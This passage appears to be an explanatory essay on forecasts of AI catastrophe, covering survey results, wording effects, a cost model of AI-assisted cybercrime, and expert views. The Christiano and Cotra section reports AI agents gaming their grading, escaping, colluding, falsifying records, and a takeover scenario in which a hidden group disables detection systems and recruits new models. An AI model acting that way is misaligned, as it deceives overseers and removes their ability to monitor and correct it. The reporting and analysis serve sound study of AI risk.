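| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. Specialists thought AI was the more likely cause of either outcome. Because both groups saw AI as the greater extinction threat, their forecasts support the worst-event reading more than the share reading.

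In a later project by the institute, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics discussed their disagreement for weeks, but this did little to close the gap. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Koçak and colleagues point out that this project also traced the disagreement mostly to forecasts and causes, not to values.

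The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people, either from any cause or directly because of AI. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe due to AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

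A 2% chance of losing a tenth of the world's population, or about 820 million people, amounts to 16.4 million expected deaths, or about 680,000 a year until 2050. That is slightly more than murder and organised violence kill in an ordinary year. The comparison is lopsided because it includes the worst that AI might do but leaves out a future nuclear war. It does show how AI could kill as many people on average as human violence does, even though the same forecast implies a 98% chance of no such catastrophe.

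Different thresholds for a catastrophe could also explain most of the gap between the panel's 0.3% by 2030 and the Delphi study's 21.5%. The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths, and the institute's panel used one 820 times as high. If AI disasters followed the formula for wars, with an exponent of 0.5, a disaster 820 times as large would be about 29 times as rare. That would turn 21.5% into about 0.75%, though nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow that formula.

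Total harm also depends on how many deaths AI prevents, so none of these figures is a forecast of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if progress is rapid, the same panel expects more than a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Gains of that size could outweigh a lot of ordinary AI harm.

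### How wording changes the answer

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, in one of the largest surveys of the field. They asked one group how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. The second median was probably higher because mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

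The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2116. These dates should be close together, since a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too. Forecasts of when AI will "match people on most tasks" can therefore differ by decades, depending on whether the question mentions tasks or jobs.

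Estimates of small probabilities are especially unreliable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. When it let another group answer in the form "one in so many" and gave examples of rare events, the median was about one in 30 million.

Even specialists in forecasting can misread their own questions. In the first round of its panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would later say that a given scenario had come true, and reported the answers as the chance of that scenario. These are different, since someone who is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow might expect 100% of people to say afterwards that it did. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

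A forecast can also change as people repeat it. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include a dictatorship or a war that most people survived. The institute's September post reports this as a 25% chance of human extinction.

### A dollar estimate of cyber harm

Instead of asking for an overall probability, Anterola and colleagues built up an estimate of what criminals would do with a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview if anyone could use it. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divided this sum among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they calculated

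added harm = extra attempts × chance of success × loss per success

For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year. One in ten succeeds and costs the victim $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. They then assumed that AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed. The added harm is

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

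| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Break-ins at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks by elite groups and states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

AI would therefore account for about 12% of the new total of $567.9 billion. It would have to add more than seven times as much harm to match what people cause without it, and all of the added harm would still come from people misusing AI.

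The $500 billion baseline is very uncertain, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between $100 billion and $1 trillion. AI adds $13.6 billion at the low end of that range and $135.8 billion at the high end. The addition is 13.6% of the baseline in every case, because all the losses rise and fall together. That percentage comes entirely from the numbers the researchers chose for extra attempts and success rates, so changing the baseline doesn't test it.

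For break-ins at large companies, the estimate uses a 60% success rate from the simulated network, which had no defenders. Multiplying the estimated chances of the separate steps gave only 8.4%, which would reduce the total to about $52 billion. But in the estimate, AI raises the success rate only of the extra attempts. If criminals also used it to raise the success rate of their existing phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, that would add another $16 billion.

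The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defences stopped half of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. The total would fall to about $0.3 billion if companies gave access only to vetted users, and double to $135.8 billion if the weights were freely downloadable. These figures also rest on assumptions, but they suggest that who can use an AI model could matter far more than a modest improvement in its abilities.

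### Christiano, Cotra and LeCun

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, his reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation well, but an AI that games its grading won't necessarily seek power over people. Christiano's forecast is also hard to score, because a "high risk" of a disaster this large could mean 10% to one person and 50% to another.

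Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators who examined OpenAI's records, gave a more specific warning in August. Compared with the cheating companies had reported six months earlier, the attack felt to her like more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and stolen answers. She was surprised by how many had worked together and by their attempts to falsify records.

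Cotra expected that within six months agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden group running inside an AI company, but she did not predict a takeover that soon. In the rest of her scenario, which takes longer, the group disables the systems meant to find it and recruits each new model, while the company hands it more and more of the work. Eventually the group controls the development of future AI, which governments and armies have come to depend on.

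"Halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Each step also gives people another chance to notice. But the first step can be tested. If investigators found such a group in early 2027, that would support Cotra's account and be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that agents misbehave visibly long before they can do serious harm. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, because a successful group would be hidden.

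The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks such fears are overstated. In a 2024 podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analyse, he argued that developers will build advanced AI gradually and improve its safeguards as they go. He also argued that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead for long. If someone builds an AI to manipulate people, he said, the targets' own AI assistants will be at least as capable and will block it, much as a filter blocks spam.

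The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Koçak and colleagues compare with LeCun, objects that LeCun's argument works only when people survive their mistakes. A company can recover from a break-in and improve its security, but people cannot recover from extinction. The argument is therefore strongest for fraud and cyberattacks, where countermeasures have a long history, and weakest for extinction.

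### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI did it in July 2025, and in September 2026 it solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Researchers' forecasts have also changed quickly. Those in Grace's survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, while respondents to a similar survey a year earlier had said 2060.

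Specialists came closer than superforecasters in predicting AI progress. That is a limited reason to give their views on risk more weight, because predicting a test score is very different from predicting a disaster. When the institute checked the tournament's early results, it found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the questions settled by then and their estimates of extinction risk.

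Experts have sometimes overestimated how quickly AI would affect the world. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, AI helped radiologists read the scans in the Swedish screening trial, but the radiologists still made the decisions. A forecaster who corrects only for underestimating AI's abilities might therefore expect its harm too soon.

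AI systems now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard where leading models give weekly estimates of the chance of various catastrophes. The models also estimate how those chances would change if AI improved faster or slower than expected. AI did badly on this kind of conditional question in the institute's earlier test, so good results on ordinary forecasting questions are not yet a reason to trust these conditional estimates.

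Forecasts of smaller, more frequent harm are the most useful for checking anyone's judgment. The institute's panel has also forecast losses from cybercrime and the chance of a less deadly AI disaster. Researchers can check those forecasts against events within a few years, whereas a forecast of a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 could be far too high or low without anyone finding out.
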